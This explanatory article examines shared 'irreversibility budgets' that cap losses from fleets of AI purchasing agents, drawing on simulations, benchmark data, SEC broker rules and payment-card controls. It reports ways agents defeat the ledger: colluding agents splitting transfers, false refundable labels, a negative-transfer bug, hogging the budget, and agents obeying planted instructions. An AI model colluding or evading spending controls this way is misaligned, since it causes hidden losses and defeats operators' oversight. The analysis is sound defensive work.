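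The company loses 25% of an order's price on average but the ledger charges 52%, so a full ledger corresponds to an average loss of 0.25/0.52, or 0.48, of the budget. Recovery also varies independently from order to order, so unusually large and small losses largely cancel out. The simulation's assumptions therefore almost guarantee that there are no overdrafts. The result for local limits is more informative because it shows how quickly a limit that is safe for ten agents fails as the fleet grows.

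When colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the local limits let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000.

### Refusing beforehand or reacting afterwards

A circuit breaker is a simpler safeguard that stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach the limit. In simulation, the fleet's losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were reported to the breaker immediately. When they were reported 50 steps late, they ended at 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than the 2.4 times with no breaker. The alert lasted 50 steps, so with that delay most of the purchases had gone through before the breaker could react.

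Khan found the same difference in real spending on language models. Five existing tools limited the number of steps or turns, or checked the cost after each call. All five exceeded a small budget in 30 out of 30 trials, while software that reserved the estimated cost before each call never did. With Khan's standard estimates, the software reserved four to six times what the calls actually cost. But the estimates can be too low when providers charge for hidden reasoning, because the limit on a call's visible output doesn't cover it.

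### Why equal shares are a poor substitute

A company could stay within the $250,000 budget without a shared ledger by giving each of its fifty agents $5,000. But the charge for a median purchase is $7,800, so the software would refuse more than half of all purchases, even on a day when no other agent bought anything. An agent could place an order of at most about $9,600. With a shared ledger, ordinary demand uses roughly 85% of the budget and goes through in full.

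Khan's experiment shows the same problem on a small scale. Each call required 31 units. Dividing 60 units among three agents gave each 20, so none could make a call. A locked pool of 60 units let one agent complete its call. Dividing 100 units gave each agent 33, and all three completed their calls.

Equal shares therefore work when each share covers the largest action an agent normally needs. Giving each purchasing agent enough for one median order would require a total budget of $390,000, and giving each enough for one order at the $50,000 cap would require $1.3 million.

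Larger sub-budgets are a useful compromise, as long as the company's own ledger still limits the total. In one simulation, a rogue workflow used up the common budget, and another workflow completed only 48% of its work. With a sub-budget of 60% of the total, the other workflow completed 89%.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved every charge, 32% of runs were overdrawn. Doubling the budget has the same effect, and it led to overdrafts in 33% of runs. In both cases, a full ledger corresponds to an average loss of 0.96 times the limit, so ordinary variation is enough to push many runs over it.

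Charges can also be too high. At four times the correct level, agents could carry out orders worth only 5% of the value they proposed. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler still prefer overcharging to undercharging, because an operator will notice refused orders but may miss a hidden loss.

A common cause can make every charge too low at once. If the event that triggers the buying also makes suppliers less willing to accept returns, the company recovers less from each order. Lowering average recovery from 75% to 25% means an average order loses 75% of its price, while its charge is still 52%. This change left 59% of runs overdrawn, although the ledger showed them within budget. If recovery falls only for orders placed during the alert, expected losses exceed the limit once those orders make up about 54% of the charges in a full ledger.

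The software could raise its charges when it detects such an event, but it would have to do so very quickly. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs were still overdrawn, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. Since the alert lasted only 50 steps, a detector that needs many purchases to recognise a pattern would be too slow.

Agents can also defeat the budget with false descriptions. When colluding agents got their final transfers classified as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and overdrew the budget in 77% of runs. Errors in the ledger's code can also defeat it. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for AI agents, lets an agent give part of its budget to another. In an early version, an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. That version also kept running agents whose dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both errors.

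### Useful work refused after a burst

When the budget equaled the limit, all routine purchases went through before the alert, but only 14% did during it. Once the budget was spent, the software also refused routine orders until the next period, although they were unrelated to the alert. A larger budget would let more of them through, but it would also allow more overdrafts.

A person could also approve exceptions. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 exceptions per period restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of possible losses. The software records exceptions separately and doesn't count approved losses towards an overdraft, so an operator whose staff approve enough exceptions could report no overdrafts while total losses exceed $250,000.

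Attackers can also exploit refusals by reserving the whole budget, so that honest agents are refused. Limiting each agent to 5% of the total makes this harder. It also cut the total value that colluding agents could move, from $459,000 to $200,000. The limit doesn't stop an attacker who can wait for the budget to renew. When a campaign was spread over three budget periods, 72% of it got through.

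### Do agents act alike?

The case for a shared budget is strongest if separate agents tend to take the same action at the same time. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench tests agents that use software tools to help customers, and AgentDojo tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. About 22% of tool calls had an outside effect, such as a payment, a refund or a deletion.

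In 165 τ-bench tasks with at least three attempts each, the task largely determined which outside action an agent took, and attempts at the same task agreed far more often than they did after the researchers shuffled the data. This is weak evidence about fleets, because agents with the same request from the same customer ought to do the same thing. The AgentDojo result is more relevant, because those agents were working on different tasks when they encountered the same planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions, an average of 84% of runs took the same outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

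Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that agents' actions are usually correlated. Their data support this for agents that share a context, but don't show how often agents in real fleets share one. The data also don't show whether losses become harder to recover at the same time, as they did in the simulation that left 59% of runs overdrawn.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) provide some further evidence from financial decisions in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared the rest. The remaining part was more alike among more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, so the pattern is less certain than its statistical significance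 suggests.

Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. When every AI trader read the same false commentary claiming that the asset was overvalued, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Acting alike can therefore help or harm, and a ledger restricts it in both cases. For example, if all fifty of a company's purchasing agents correctly recognise a bargain, the ledger will still make the company miss most of it.

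### Limits before trading in finance

Stockbrokers already have to use a similar control. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must automatically reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that losses can build up quickly in electronic markets, so brokers must count orders when they enter them, not when trades happen. They may count an order at less than its full value if a reasonable model shows that it is unlikely to go through, but they must keep checking the model's accuracy.

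The rule also lets a broker divide a customer's limit into fixed shares. A broker that gives a customer a $1 million limit across five exchanges may set $200,000 for each, but it can't then raise the limit on one exchange even if the customer has used less on the others.

A shared limit works only if every action has to pass through it. Knight Capital, a trading firm, had a limit for the whole firm, but its financial controls could not block orders that exceeded it. In August 2012, according to the SEC (2013), a software error caused Knight to send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million. The account that received the trades was not linked to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure.

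The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) tells brokers with separate control systems to coordinate them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, finds that some firms still rely too much on separate controls without considering them together.

### Which harms could a ledger cover?

An irreversibility budget requires a system to set a deduction for each action before it happens, record it in a ledger that agents can't alter or avoid, and take it from an identified owner's account. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the budget only in simulation. They did measure the ledger's speed, and reserving and confirming a deduction took 2.6 millionths of a second. But the ledger was in memory on one computer, and agents spread over many computers would need slower coordination and permanent records.

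Payments come closest to meeting these conditions. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes how companies can already give AI agents payment cards with individual spending limits and approve or decline each charge before it goes through. A limit can also cover all of one cardholder's cards. However, Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* warns that later tips and fees can push spending over the limit and that the running total can be up to 30 seconds out of date. Fifty agents reacting to one alert could easily all buy within that time.

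A company could keep its own, stricter ledger and use it to answer Stripe's approval requests. If the company doesn't reply within two seconds (the default limit), the card's standard rules apply, so those rules have to be strict enough for a day when the ledger is down.

Some other harms have no agreed price but are easy to count. An operator could limit how many customer records its agents delete in a day, or how many hours of downtime they may risk. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for losses that have no common unit.

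A shared budget doesn't yet work for effects on beliefs, skills and diversity. A developer can't say before a conversation how much it will distort someone's beliefs, and has no record afterwards that shows whether an estimate was right. A student may lose a skill over a hundred sessions, none of which has a measurable effect alone. The effect of one more AI-assisted story on diversity depends on all the others. If a developer counted the same guessed amount of harm for every conversation, the budget would only limit the number of conversations, and the software would block people because they arrived late in the day.

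It is also difficult to decide who should own the budget. The company with fifty purchasing agents has a reason to set its charges carefully because it risks its own money. When outsiders bear the harm, low charges let the company do more business, and it may never learn that they were too low. When twenty employers reject the same applicant, the account would have to belong to the applicant, and every employer would have to consult it. Blocking a rejection would also require an employer to interview someone it had decided against, whereas blocking an order leaves the company as it was.
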